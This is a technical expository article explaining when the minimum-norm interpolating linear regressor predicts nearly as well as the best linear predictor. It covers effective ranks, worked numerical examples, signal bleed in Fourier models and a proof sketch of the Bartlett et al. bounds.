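# Why the minimum-norm interpolating linear regressor can match the best linear predictor

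## Linear regression with more parameters than data points

Linear regression predicts a number (the label) from a list of measured quantities (the inputs) by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The weights are the model's parameters, and fitting the model means choosing them using examples with known labels. Those labels usually contain noise, such as measurement error or the effects of factors missing from the inputs. If there are fewer parameters than examples, normally no choice of weights reproduces every noisy label, so the method of least squares minimizes the total squared error instead. But infinitely many choices reproduce every label exactly, including its noise, when there are more parameters than examples.

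Of all the linear models that fit a set of noisy labels exactly, the one with the shortest parameter vector sometimes predicts new data almost as well as the best possible linear rule. Researchers call this benign overfitting. It depends on how the inputs vary and on which of their directions carry the signal. It is among the clearest exceptions to statisticians' long-held view that an exact fit to noisy labels is a sign that a model will predict badly.

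### The model and the best linear predictor

Let x be a vector of p inputs with mean zero, and suppose that the label is

y = xᵀθ* + ε,

where θ* is a fixed but unknown vector of p parameters and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. A training set consists of n independent draws of x and y. Stacking the n input vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and the labels and noise values as vectors y and ε, gives y = Xθ* + ε.

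The squared loss of a parameter vector θ on one example is (y − xᵀθ)². Its average over the n training examples, ‖y − Xθ‖²/n, is the training error. Its average over new draws from the same distribution is the expected loss. On a new draw the prediction misses by ε − xᵀ(θ − θ*). Squaring this and averaging removes the cross term, because the noise has mean zero and is independent of x, and leaves

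expected loss of θ = σ² + (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*), with Σ = E[xxᵀ].

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The second term is never negative, so no linear rule does better than θ*, the best linear predictor. Its expected loss is σ², which is unavoidable because nothing in x helps predict ε. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, writes θ* as Σ⁻¹E[yx]. This formula still gives the best linear predictor when the relation between x and y is curved, though the remaining error then comes from the curvature as well as the noise.

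The term (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*) is the excess risk of an estimate θ̂, the expected loss on new data beyond the unavoidable σ². The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of Σ form the covariance spectrum, and each λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along one principal direction vᵢ. The excess risk equals the sum over i of λᵢ(vᵢᵀ(θ̂ − θ*))². An error of size 1 in the parameters therefore adds 1 to the expected loss if it lies along a direction with variance 1, but only 0.001 if it lies along a direction with variance 0.001. Fitting noisy labels exactly carries the noise into the parameter estimate, where it adds little to the expected loss if it lies along low-variance directions.

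### Infinitely many exact fits, and the shortest of them

An interpolator is a vector θ with Xθ = y, so its training error is zero. This is a system of n equations in p unknowns. When p exceeds n, the n input vectors are normally linearly independent, and if they are, the system has a solution for any labels y. Adding any vector v with Xv = 0 to a solution gives another solution, and these vectors v form a space of dimension p − n.

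All these solutions agree on the training inputs, but on a new input x two of them differ by xᵀv, which can be arbitrarily large. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that one could even choose an interpolator that matches random labels on the test data. How well an interpolator predicts therefore depends on which exact fit one chooses.

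To find the shortest, split any θ into Xᵀα + v, where Xᵀα is a weighted sum of the training inputs and Xv = 0. The two parts are perpendicular, so ‖θ‖² = ‖Xᵀα‖² + ‖v‖². The part v adds length and does nothing for the fit, so the shortest interpolator has v = 0. What remains is XXᵀα = y, a system of n equations in n unknowns with one solution, and hence

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest weight vector that fits every data point exactly. Take a single data point with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. The weight vectors (5, 0) and (−1, 3) both fit it, with lengths 5 and about 3.16. The minimum-norm interpolator is (1, 2), with length about 2.24. It puts more weight on the larger input because a given amount of weight there changes the prediction more. With many data points, it likewise uses high-variance directions first to fit the signal.

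Two standard procedures end at this vector although neither asks for the shortest exact fit. Gradient descent lowers the training error in small steps. Starting from θ⁽⁰⁾ = 0, it repeats

θ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + tXᵀ(y − Xθ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

Every step adds Xᵀ times some vector, so every iterate is a weighted sum of training inputs and its v-part stays at zero. If the step size t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the iterates converge to a least-squares solution, which here is the only interpolator with v = 0. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give this proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. The starting point matters because the iterates would keep any v-part it had. The algorithm matters too. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, in various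 regimes reaches the interpolator whose largest coordinate in absolute value is smallest, so theorems about the Euclidean norm do not automatically apply to it.

The other way to reach θ̂ is through ridge regression, which minimises ‖y − Xθ‖² + τ‖θ‖², where τ > 0 sets how strongly long parameter vectors are penalised. Its solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y, which also has v = 0, since a nonzero v would raise the penalty without improving the fit. As τ falls to zero, this formula becomes the one for θ̂, so much of the literature calls minimum-norm interpolation "ridgeless" regression. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, use this to analyse both methods together.

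### Which error is zero and which is not

Claims that the interpolator "matches" the best linear predictor are easy to misread, because the two differ sharply on the training data. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, write out both kinds of loss for an arbitrary linear predictor. For the two of interest here they come to this:

| | Best linear predictor θ* | Minimum-norm interpolator θ̂ |
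|---|---|---|
| Training error | ‖ε‖²/n, close to σ² for large n | exactly 0 |
| Expected loss on new data | exactly σ² | σ² plus the excess risk |
| Excess risk | 0 | tends to 0 in the favourable case |
| Expected loss minus training error | close to 0 | close to σ² in the favourable case |

The expected losses of θ̂ and θ* converge, but their training errors stay about σ² apart however much data there is, because θ̂ fits the noise ε and θ* does not. No linear rule has an expected loss below σ², so every linear interpolator of noisy labels has a gap of at least σ² between its training error and its expected loss. A gap of that size can therefore occur even when the predictions are as good as possible.

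### The signal term and the noise term

The formula for θ̂ is linear in the labels, so the contributions of θ* and ε separate. Substituting y = Xθ* + ε gives

θ̂ − θ* = −Πθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, with Π = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

The matrix Π projects onto the directions that no combination of the training inputs reaches. Inserting this difference into the excess risk and averaging over the noise, with X held fixed, removes the cross term again:

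average excess risk = θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ* + σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹].

The first part is the signal term, which statisticians usually call the bias, and it would remain even if the labels had no noise. The training data contain no information about Πθ*, so the interpolator sets that part of the parameter vector to zero, and Σ determines how much this omission adds to the excess risk. The second part is the noise term, or variance. It is the expected loss from fitting the interpolator to pure noise when the true function is zero, and it does not depend on θ*. For a single draw of the noise, the cross term may not be zero, but Tsigler and Bartlett note that the excess risk is still at most twice the sum of the separate signal and noise errors.

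Benign overfitting needs both terms to be small, and neither is small by default. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the noise term stays large. Suppose p = n and the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction. The noise term is then σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]. With high probability, all n eigenvalues of XXᵀ are at most a constant times n, so the trace of its inverse is at least a positive constant. The excess risk therefore stays above a fixed fraction of σ² even as n grows.

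### The classical rate and the case against exact fits

When p is well below n, the same kind of calculation gives the standard result that the excess risk is about σ²p/n, all of it from the noise term. Each additional parameter therefore adds about σ²/n. The least-squares estimate is unique in this case, and X(θ̂ − θ*) is the projection of the noise vector onto the p-dimensional column space of X. The expected squared length of that projection is σ²p. Since XᵀX is close to nΣ when n is much larger than p, the squared length is also close to n times the excess risk.

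For Gaussian inputs, the expected excess risk of least squares is exactly σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1. With n = 100, this is 0.11σ² at p = 10, 1.02σ² at p = 50 and 10σ² at p = 90. The expected training error, σ²(1 − p/n), is 0.9σ², 0.5σ² and 0.1σ² at the same values of p. When p < n, a training error close to zero therefore does indicate very poor prediction.

Mourtada proves that, for any distribution of the inputs, no method can guarantee an expected excess risk below σ²p/(n − p + 1) for every θ*, and that least squares attains the best possible guarantee. When p exceeds n and Σ has full rank, the data contain no information about Πθ*, which could be arbitrarily large, so no method has a finite guarantee over all θ*. Every positive result about interpolation must therefore assume something about where θ* lies relative to the spectrum of Σ.

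General learning theory supported the same expectation. The classical theory bounds the gap between training error and expected loss for all models in a class at once, and the bound loosens as the class becomes more flexible (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Linear rules with p ≥ n can fit any labels, so without a further restriction such a bound gives no useful limit on the gap. Textbooks turned this into a rule of thumb. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes one textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

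Neither argument shows that interpolators with p > n predict badly. An empty bound is not evidence of poor prediction. The σ²p/n calculation assumes that XᵀX is close to nΣ, which breaks down as p nears n and is false beyond it, where XᵀX has p − n zero eigenvalues. Extending the upward trend past p = n was therefore an extrapolation. In many models the expected loss falls again there, a pattern that Belkin and colleagues call double descent.

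### The experiments that reopened the question

The behaviour of neural networks cast doubt on the extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and on copies of it with altered labels. One network, with about 1.65 million parameters and no explicit regularization (no penalty or similar device against overfitting), correctly classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the same network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy fell to chance level, at 9.78%.

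The intermediate cases, in which only some labels were random, are the most relevant to noise. The experimenters gave each image a random label with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every probability, while their test error rose steadily towards 90%. In the intermediate cases, networks that had memorised many wrong labels still classified new images better than chance. The experiment could not separate the effect of fitting wrong labels from the effect of having fewer correct ones.

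The same paper studied linear models as a simpler version of the puzzle. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a minimum-norm exact fit built from pairwise similarities between images had a test error of 1.2%, and adding regularization did not improve it. MNIST has few wrong labels, so this result is little evidence about how well exact fits tolerate noise. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm of the exact fit rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved to 0.6%. Minimizing the norm can single out one exact fit among those built on the same inputs, but the norm is a poor guide for comparing fits built on different inputs.

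### Matching along a sequence of problems

"Matches the best linear predictor" is a statement about a limit as n grows. The textbook limit keeps the problem fixed, but if p is finite, n eventually exceeds it and no linear predictor can fit the noisy labels exactly. The theory therefore considers a sequence of regression problems, one for each n, in which p, Σ and θ* may all change with n. Alternatively, p can be infinite from the start, with Σ fixed. Overfitting is benign along such a sequence if the excess risk of θ̂ tends to zero while the noise variance does not. Barzilai and Shamir describe this as the standard notion in the literature.

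The definition doesn't specify how p grows, and results that look contradictory often make different assumptions about it. Hastie and colleagues mostly keep p/n near a constant. Zhou and colleagues first send the number of weak inputs to infinity for each n, then let n grow. Bartlett and colleagues allow any sequence of covariance matrices Σₙ and characterize the benign ones using effective rank, a count of directions weighted by how equal their variances are.

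## A worked example with a few strong and many weak directions

A direct calculation shows how an exact fit to noisy labels can predict well. The inputs need a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and very many low-variance directions, which the interpolator uses to fit the noise. The calculation starts with the simpler case where every direction has the same variance. In that case the noise adds almost no prediction error, but the interpolator learns almost nothing.

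### All directions equal

Suppose the inputs are isotropic Gaussian with variance 1, and p is far above n. The n × n Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the inner products of the training inputs. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one input vector, which is close to p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products with random signs, so its typical size is √p. Because p is far above n, the whole matrix is close to p times the identity.

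From this, Tsigler and Bartlett work out both parts of the excess risk informally. With Σ = I the noise term is σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹], the trace of an n × n matrix close to I/p, so it is about σ²n/p. For the signal term, recall that the interpolator keeps only the part of θ* that lies in the span of the training inputs. That span is a randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space, so on average it contains a fraction n/p of ‖θ*‖². Together,

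excess risk ≈ (1 − n/p)‖θ*‖² + σ²n/p.

With n = 1,000, p = 100,000 and σ² = ‖θ*‖² = 1, the noise term is 0.01 and the signal term is 0.99, which add up to an excess risk of 1. Always predicting zero also has an excess risk of ‖θ*‖² = 1, so the interpolator does no better on new inputs, even though it fits all 1,000 training labels exactly. Adding more directions reduces the noise term further but loses more of the signal.

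### Adding a strong block

Now let k directions have variance 1 and N directions have a much smaller variance s², so that p = k + N. All inputs are independent and Gaussian, and θ* is zero in the weak directions. Zhou and colleagues call the weak inputs "junk features" because the label does not depend on them.

Split the input matrix into its strong columns X_S and its weak columns X_W, and split θ̂ into θ̂_S and θ̂_W in the same way. The Gram matrix is then a sum,

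XXᵀ = X_S X_Sᵀ + X_W X_Wᵀ.

The weak part behaves like the Gram matrix in the isotropic case, scaled by s². Its diagonal entries are close to Ns², and its off-diagonal entries are about s²√N. Each off-diagonal entry is relatively small, but there are about n² of them and together they can matter. The eigenvalues of X_W X_Wᵀ lie roughly between s²(√N − √n)² and s²(√N + √n)². They are all close to Ns² only if N is far above n. In that case

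θ̂_S = X_Sᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y ≈ X_Sᵀ(X_S X_Sᵀ + Ns²I)⁻¹y.

This is the formula for ridge regression on the strong inputs alone, with penalty τ = Ns². The penalty is the total variance of the weak directions, not a value someone chose. Zhou and colleagues prove that if n and Ns² stay fixed while N goes to infinity, the expected loss of the interpolator tends to that of ridge regression on the strong inputs.

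When k is far below n, X_SᵀX_S is close to nI, and the ridge solution simplifies to

θ̂_S ≈ (nθ*_S + X_Sᵀε)/(n + Ns²).

The true parameters therefore appear in θ̂_S multiplied by n/(n + Ns²), which is slightly less than 1 if Ns² is far below n. This shrinkage adds ‖θ*‖²(Ns²/(n + Ns²))² to the excess risk. The vector X_Sᵀε has k coordinates, each with variance nσ², so the noise in the strong block adds σ²kn/(n + Ns²)². That is at most σ²k/n, the classical excess risk from estimating k parameters.

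The weak block must fit the residual r = y − X_Sθ̂_S that the strong block leaves on the training set. The shortest weight vector θ̂_W with X_Wθ̂_W = r has squared length rᵀ(X_W X_Wᵀ)⁻¹r ≈ ‖r‖²/(Ns²). Each weak direction has variance s², so these weights add s² times their squared length, or about ‖r‖²/N, to the excess risk. Since r is mostly label noise, ‖r‖² is about σ²n and the contribution is about σ²n/N. This doesn't depend on s² because halving s² doubles the squared length needed to fit the noise but halves the excess risk per unit of squared length.

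Adding the three contributions gives

excess risk ≈ ‖θ*‖²(Ns²/(n + Ns²))² + σ²k/n + σ²n/N.

The residual also contains the part of the signal that the strong block missed. This multiplies the first term by 1 + n/N, a negligible increase when N is much larger than n.

### The three conditions

For all three terms to vanish as n grows, k must be far below n, n far below N, and Ns² far below n. This means there must be few strong directions and many weak ones, and the total variance of the weak ones must not be too large. The last two requirements conflict unless s² is very small, because adding weak directions of a given variance dilutes the noise but also raises the penalty on the signal. Zhou and colleagues avoid this conflict by letting s² fall in proportion to 1/N. If s² fell more slowly, Ns² would grow without bound as N increased, and the predictions would shrink to zero.

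Barzilai and Shamir prove a risk bound for a strong block and an equal-variance weak block, without requiring Gaussian inputs. For the Euclidean norm, their bound gives the same three conditions as the rough calculation, which Bartlett and colleagues had already proved necessary and sufficient. Barzilai and Shamir also point out that only the analysis uses the division into blocks. The formula for θ̂ does not specify which directions are strong, and the strong directions need not coincide with individual inputs.

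*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives an example of how such a spectrum can arise. Suppose m sensors all measure one quantity with variance 1, and each adds independent error with variance v. The average reading is a strong direction, and the m − 1 independent contrasts between sensors are weak directions that contain only error. The covariance matrix of the readings has one eigenvalue equal to m + v and m − 1 eigenvalues equal to v. Rescaling the strong variance to 1 gives s² = v/(m + v) and N = m − 1, so with many sensors Ns² is close to v. Extra sensors therefore spread the noise over more directions and leave the penalty almost unchanged. With a single training example, the interpolator keeps a fraction 1/(1 + v) of the signal, so it needs well over v examples to keep most of it.

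### Numbers, and what happens when a condition fails

This example has n = 1,000 data points, k = 10 strong directions, N = 100,000 weak directions with s² = 0.001, and σ² = ‖θ*‖² = 1. The implicit penalty Ns² is 100. The approximation gives an excess risk of about 0.028, made up of (100/1,100)² ≈ 0.008 from the signal, 0.01 from the noise in the strong block and 0.01 from the noise in the weak block. The interpolator therefore has zero training error and an expected loss of about 1.03, compared with 1.00 for the best linear predictor.

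The approximation can be inaccurate when its conditions don't hold, so the table below uses more precise formulas from Montanari (2025), *Overparametrized models*. Each of the last three rows changes one number from the first row.

| Setting | Signal term | Noise term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, N = 100,000, s² = 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 1.03 |
| s² raised to 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
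| N cut to 1,100 | below 0.001 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| k raised to 500 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Raising s² to 1 brings back the isotropic case. The implicit penalty is 100,000, a hundred times the number of data points, so the strong block keeps about 1% of the signal. The noise is as harmless as before, but the predictor is no better than one that always predicts zero.

Cutting N to 1,100 lowers the penalty to 1.1, and the interpolator recovers the signal almost perfectly, but the noise term is about nine times σ². The expression σ²n/N would give only 0.91σ². It is inaccurate here because X_W X_Wᵀ is no longer close to a multiple of the identity. Its eigenvalues run from about 0.002 to 4.2, compared with 81 to 121 in the first row. Fitting noise along an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue takes very large weights. Having more parameters than data points is therefore not enough to keep the noise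 term small, and having only slightly more makes it especially large.

With k = 500, the strong block has half as many parameters as there are data points, and most of the excess error is the ordinary error from estimating those parameters.

Even in the favourable case, using the weak directions to absorb the noise makes predictions slightly worse. Someone who knew which ten directions were strong could run ordinary least squares on those alone and get an excess risk of σ²k/(n − k − 1), about 0.010. The interpolator's excess risk is 0.027, which is surprisingly close given that it has fitted all the noise.

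### Why the absorbed noise barely affects new predictions

In the first row of the table, the weak block changes the prediction at a typical training point by about σ, since it has to reproduce the noise there. It changes the prediction at a new point by only about 0.1σ, because in high dimensions the new point's weak features are nearly orthogonal to those of the training points.

The weak weights are θ̂_W ≈ X_Wᵀr/(Ns²), a sum of the weak parts of the training inputs, each multiplied by its residual and divided by Ns². For a prediction at x, each training point xᵢ therefore contributes its residual rᵢ times the inner product of the weak parts of x and xᵢ, divided by Ns². If x is the training point xᵢ, that inner product is about Ns² = 100, so the term for xᵢ supplies the full residual rᵢ. If x is a new point, its inner product with each training point sums 100,000 small products with random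 signs and typically has size s²√N ≈ 0.3. The weak parts of the two vectors are then within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular.

The prediction at a new point therefore includes about 0.003 of each training residual, with a random sign. The thousand contributions partly cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.003 × √1,000 ≈ 0.1 times σ. Squaring this gives 0.01σ², which is the σ²n/N in the formula. The interpolator is like a smooth ridge fit with a very narrow spike at each training point, just tall enough to reach the noisy label, and new points almost never land on a spike.

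The weights look much worse than the predictions. The squared length of θ̂_W is about 10, whereas that of θ* is 1, so more than nine tenths of the squared length of θ̂ is fitted noise. Anyone who compared θ̂ with θ* coordinate by coordinate would conclude that the regression had failed.

Ridge regression is an idealized version of the same mechanism. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) rewrite it as minimum-norm interpolation with n artificial inputs added, one for each training point. The i-th artificial input equals √τ at training point i and zero at every other point, including all new ones. Its weight absorbs the residual at point i and never affects a new prediction. In the worked example, the weak directions also absorb residuals, but their inner products with new points are small instead of zero, which produces the error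 term σ²n/N.

One can also create this effect deliberately by adding random low-variance inputs to a regression. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) has a theorem that computing the minimum-norm least-squares fit with these inputs and then discarding their weights is equivalent to ridge regression. It also quotes an earlier comment that this is an "arguably bizarre but viable regularization strategy". However, the fit no longer reproduces the training labels after those weights are discarded.

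### When an exact fit shrinks the signal too much

The weak block can impose too large a penalty. Ranade and Sahai isolate this effect in a model with one strong direction and no label noise. The weak parts of the training inputs are exactly perpendicular to each other and equally long, so no approximation is needed. In the units used here, one of their cases has N = 50,000, s² = 0.01 and n = 500, so Ns² equals n and the interpolator keeps half of the signal. Its test error is 0.2525, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The formula above, with the factor 1 + n/N included, gives exactly this number.

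The best weighted sum of the same training inputs needs only about 15 data points to reach the same test error. It gives the strong direction nearly its full weight, which also scales up the weak parts that come with it, so its predictions overshoot the labels at the training points. Ranade and Sahai prove that when n is far above Ns⁴ but far below Ns², any weighted sum of training inputs that predicts well overshoots so much that its training error is larger than that of always predicting zero. An exact fit in that range gives the strong direction too little weight.

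A simple correction is to multiply the whole interpolator by a constant c above 1. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) proves that this can lower the expected loss when the variances are very unequal and the signal lies mainly in the high-variance directions. The best constant is the ratio of E[θ̂ᵀΣθ*] to E[θ̂ᵀΣθ̂]. In the example with Ns² = 100, it is about 1.08 and lowers the excess risk only from 0.027 to 0.022. If s² is 0.01 instead, so that Ns² equals n, the best constant is about 1.9 and the excess risk falls from 0.26 to 0.06.

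The scaled predictor in this second case has a training error of about 1.5. In the isotropic case without noise, the best scaling constant is exactly 1, even though the interpolator has lost almost all of the signal. Rescaling helps only when the remaining signal lies in directions that matter more for prediction than the directions that contain the fitted noise.

### The same calculation with sound-like waves

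Muthukumar and colleagues reach the same result through signal processing. Each input is a single number t between 0 and 1, and the n training inputs are evenly spaced rather than random. The regression uses p waves of increasing frequency, e^(2πimt) for m = 0, 1, …, p − 1, where p is a multiple of n.

On such a grid, the waves with frequencies m, m + n, m + 2n and so on, called aliases, take identical values at every training point. The aliases differ between grid points and are uncorrelated when averaged over all t.

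Suppose first that the labels are pure noise. The n lowest frequencies can fit them exactly, with an expected squared coefficient of σ²/n each, so the excess risk is σ². With all p frequencies available, each of those n waves has p/n aliases, counting itself, that take the same values at the training points. The minimum-norm solution splits each original coefficient equally among the aliases, so each new coefficient is n/p times the original. There are p/n times as many coefficients, but each squared coefficient is (n/p)² times as large, so the excess risk falls to σ²n/p. The aliases add up to the noise at the grid points, but between those points they are out of phase and largely cancel.

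The minimum-norm fit divides a true signal in the same way. If the correct function is the constant 1, the fit gives the constant wave a coefficient of only n/p and spreads the rest over its aliases. Muthukumar and colleagues call this "signal bleed".

Giving the waves unequal variances prevents it. If λ₍ₘ₎ is the variance of the wave with frequency m, the fraction of the constant signal that stays in the right place, its survival factor, is

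λ₍₀₎/(λ₍₀₎ + λ₍ₙ₎ + λ₍₂ₙ₎ + …).

Let the k lowest frequencies have variance 1 and the rest variance s². Each strong wave then has p/n − 1 ≈ N/n weak aliases, so the survival factor is about 1/(1 + Ns²/n) = n/(n + Ns²). This is the shrinkage factor from the ridge calculation, derived here without random matrices. The part of the signal that leaks into the aliases also causes errors at new points, which the paper calls contamination. The squared contamination is about n/N times the signal term, the same small correction as before.

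Together, the survival factors act as a filter. To recover the signal, they must be close to 1 at the signal's frequencies. Label noise spreads evenly over the n groups of aliases, so to dissipate it the factors must be close to 0 in nearly all groups. Both conditions can hold only if the signal occupies far fewer than n frequencies. This argument does not require the variances to have only two levels. For spectra that decline gradually, Muthukumar and colleagues link survival and contamination to the two effective ranks in Bartlett and colleagues' general theorem.

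## Finite-sample bounds on the cost of fitting the noise

In most data the variances decline gradually, with no clear boundary between strong and weak directions. Bartlett and colleagues found a rule for placing the boundary in any spectrum and proved that the resulting estimate of the noise term is correct up to a constant factor. Their bounds hold for finite n and any number of parameters, including infinitely many.

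### Two effective ranks and a boundary

Remove the k directions with the highest variance and consider the tail that remains. Its two effective ranks are

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λᵢ / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

The effective rank r_k is the total variance of the tail divided by its largest variance, and R_k is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the tail has N equal variances, both ranks equal N, and unequal variances make both smaller. The ranks satisfy 1 ≤ r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

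R_k can be much larger than r_k, because one large variance lowers r_k much more. With one direction of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.001, the total variance is 1,001, so r₀ is 1,001, while R₀ is about 501,000.

The boundary k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1. If no k qualifies, k* is infinite. If S is the total variance of the tail beyond k*, then r_{k*} ≥ bn is equivalent to λ_{k*+1} ≤ S/(bn). Since k* − 1 does not satisfy the first condition, λ_{k*} is larger than S/(bn). The head therefore contains exactly the directions with variance above S/(bn).

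This matches the worked example, where the weak block acted as a ridge penalty equal to its total variance. The training inputs have a total squared length of about nλᵢ along direction i. A direction belongs to the head if nλᵢ exceeds the tail's penalty S, up to the factor b. With n = 1,000, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.001, r₉ is 101 and r₁₀ is 100,000. The rule gives k* = 10 for every b up to 100, so it identifies the ten strong directions without the split being specified in advance.

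### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the inputs and labels have mean zero. The rescaled coordinates vᵢᵀx/√λᵢ must be independent and subgaussian, which means that large values are about as rare as for a Gaussian variable. At every x, the noise must be subgaussian with mean zero and variance at least σ². The zero mean implies that the true relation between x and y is linear. The training inputs must still span n dimensions after any one principal direction is removed. Jointly Gaussian inputs and labels satisfy all these conditions if Σ has more than n positive eigenvalues.

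Under these assumptions, there are constants b, c and c₁, all greater than 1, that depend only on the subgaussian constant of the inputs. The theorem has two cases.

- If k* ≥ n/c₁, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c.
- If k* < n/c₁, the expected excess risk is at least (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}). With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is also at most

c‖θ*‖²λ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)} + c ln(1/δ) σ_y² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

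Here δ can be any number below 1 with ln(1/δ) < n/c, and σ_y² is the subgaussian constant of the noise, which equals σ² for Gaussian noise. The first part of the upper bound covers the signal term and is small when r₀ is far below n. The second part covers the noise term and contains the same expression as the lower bound, so the noise term is of order σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, traces the two fractions to simpler problems. The noise term is σ²k/n in ordinary regression with k parameters, and σ²n/p in an isotropic problem with p much larger than n. The expression for a general spectrum adds these two terms, with k* in place of k and R_{k*} in place of p. In the worked example both fractions are 0.01, so the expression gives 0.02σ², compared with the more precise value of 0.018σ².

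The theorem also predicts the failure in the version of the example with only 1,100 weak directions. There r₁₀ is 1,100 and every other r_k is smaller, so no k qualifies if b is above 1.1. The first case then applies, and the excess risk is at least σ²/c. The actual noise term was about nine times σ², so this bound gives little idea of the size of the failure.

### From a trace to a sum over directions

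The proof of the noise bound starts from the trace formula for the noise term. Let zᵢ be the vector of the n training values of the i-th rescaled coordinate. Its entries are independent with variance 1, so its squared length is close to n. In this notation the Gram matrix is A = XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, and the trace becomes a sum with one term per direction:

noise term = σ² Σᵢ λᵢ² zᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ.

This step needs the explicit formula for θ̂. Barzilai and Shamir point out that interpolators that minimize other norms usually have no such formula, so the argument does not carry over to them directly.

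Each term is awkward to estimate because zᵢ appears in A as well. Bartlett and colleagues therefore remove one direction at a time. Let A₋ᵢ be the Gram matrix without λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which describes how an inverse changes when one adds a matrix of rank one, turns the term for direction i into

λᵢ² zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²zᵢ / (1 + λᵢzᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹zᵢ)².

Now zᵢ is independent of A₋ᵢ and has no preferred direction relative to its eigenvectors, so bounds on the eigenvalues of A₋ᵢ are enough to estimate the whole fraction.

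### Why the tail's Gram matrix must be well conditioned

Those eigenvalue bounds come from the tail, meaning the directions beyond k. Let A_k be the tail's contribution to the Gram matrix. For a fixed unit vector u, uᵀA_ku = Σ_{i>k} λᵢ(uᵀzᵢ)², a weighted sum of independent terms whose mean is the tail's total variance. A standard inequality shows that this sum is usually close to its mean.

The proof needs this for every unit vector u at once. It is enough to check a finite grid of at most 9ⁿ unit vectors, chosen so that every other unit vector lies within distance 1/4 of one of them. To make a failure anywhere on the grid unlikely, the chance of failure at each point must be below about 9⁻ⁿ. Demanding that much certainty adds an error of order nλ_{k+1}. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−n/c), all n eigenvalues of A_k therefore lie between

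(1/c)Σ_{i>k} λᵢ − cnλ_{k+1} and c(Σ_{i>k} λᵢ + nλ_{k+1}).

The lower limit is useful only if the total variance of the tail, S, is well above nλ_{k+1}. Dividing both by λ_{k+1} gives the condition r_k ≥ bn, which is used to define k*. At k*, all n eigenvalues of the tail's Gram matrix are within a constant factor of S, so the tail can fit any vector of n noise values without very large weights.

### The price of a head direction and of the tail

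For a direction i in the head, A₋ᵢ is the tail's Gram matrix plus the contributions of the other head directions. Adding these contributions cannot lower any eigenvalue, so every eigenvalue of A₋ᵢ is at least S/c. It can raise at most k* eigenvalues far above S. When k* is a small fraction of n, most of the length of zᵢ therefore lies along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are still of order S.

Apart from constants, zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²zᵢ is then at most n/S² and zᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹zᵢ is at least n/S. Dropping the 1 in the denominator can only increase the fraction, so the term for direction i is at most of order

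λᵢ²(n/S²) / (λᵢn/S)² = 1/n.

Both λᵢ and S cancel, so each head direction adds about σ²/n to the noise term, like a parameter in classical regression. Increasing the direction's variance does not increase this amount. The k* head directions together add about σ²k*/n.

*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) shows that the size of a head variance matters little. It uses a standard approximation in which the noise term is σ²v/(1 − v), where v lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on n and the spectrum. The paper proves that adding a matrix of rank k to Σ changes v by at most 3k/n, however large the added matrix is.

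The tail terms can be bounded directly, without removing directions one at a time. Every eigenvalue of A is at least S/c, so the term λᵢ²zᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ is at most of order nλᵢ²/S². One factor of λᵢ appears because the interpolator puts more of the noise into directions with higher variance, and the other because errors in those directions affect predictions more. Summing over the tail gives a bound of order nΣ_{i>k*} λᵢ²/S², which is n/R_{k*}.

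Moving the boundary to treat some head directions as part of the tail cannot lower the bound by more than a constant factor. The variances of these directions all exceed S/(bn), so each would contribute more than 1/(b²n) under the tail formula.

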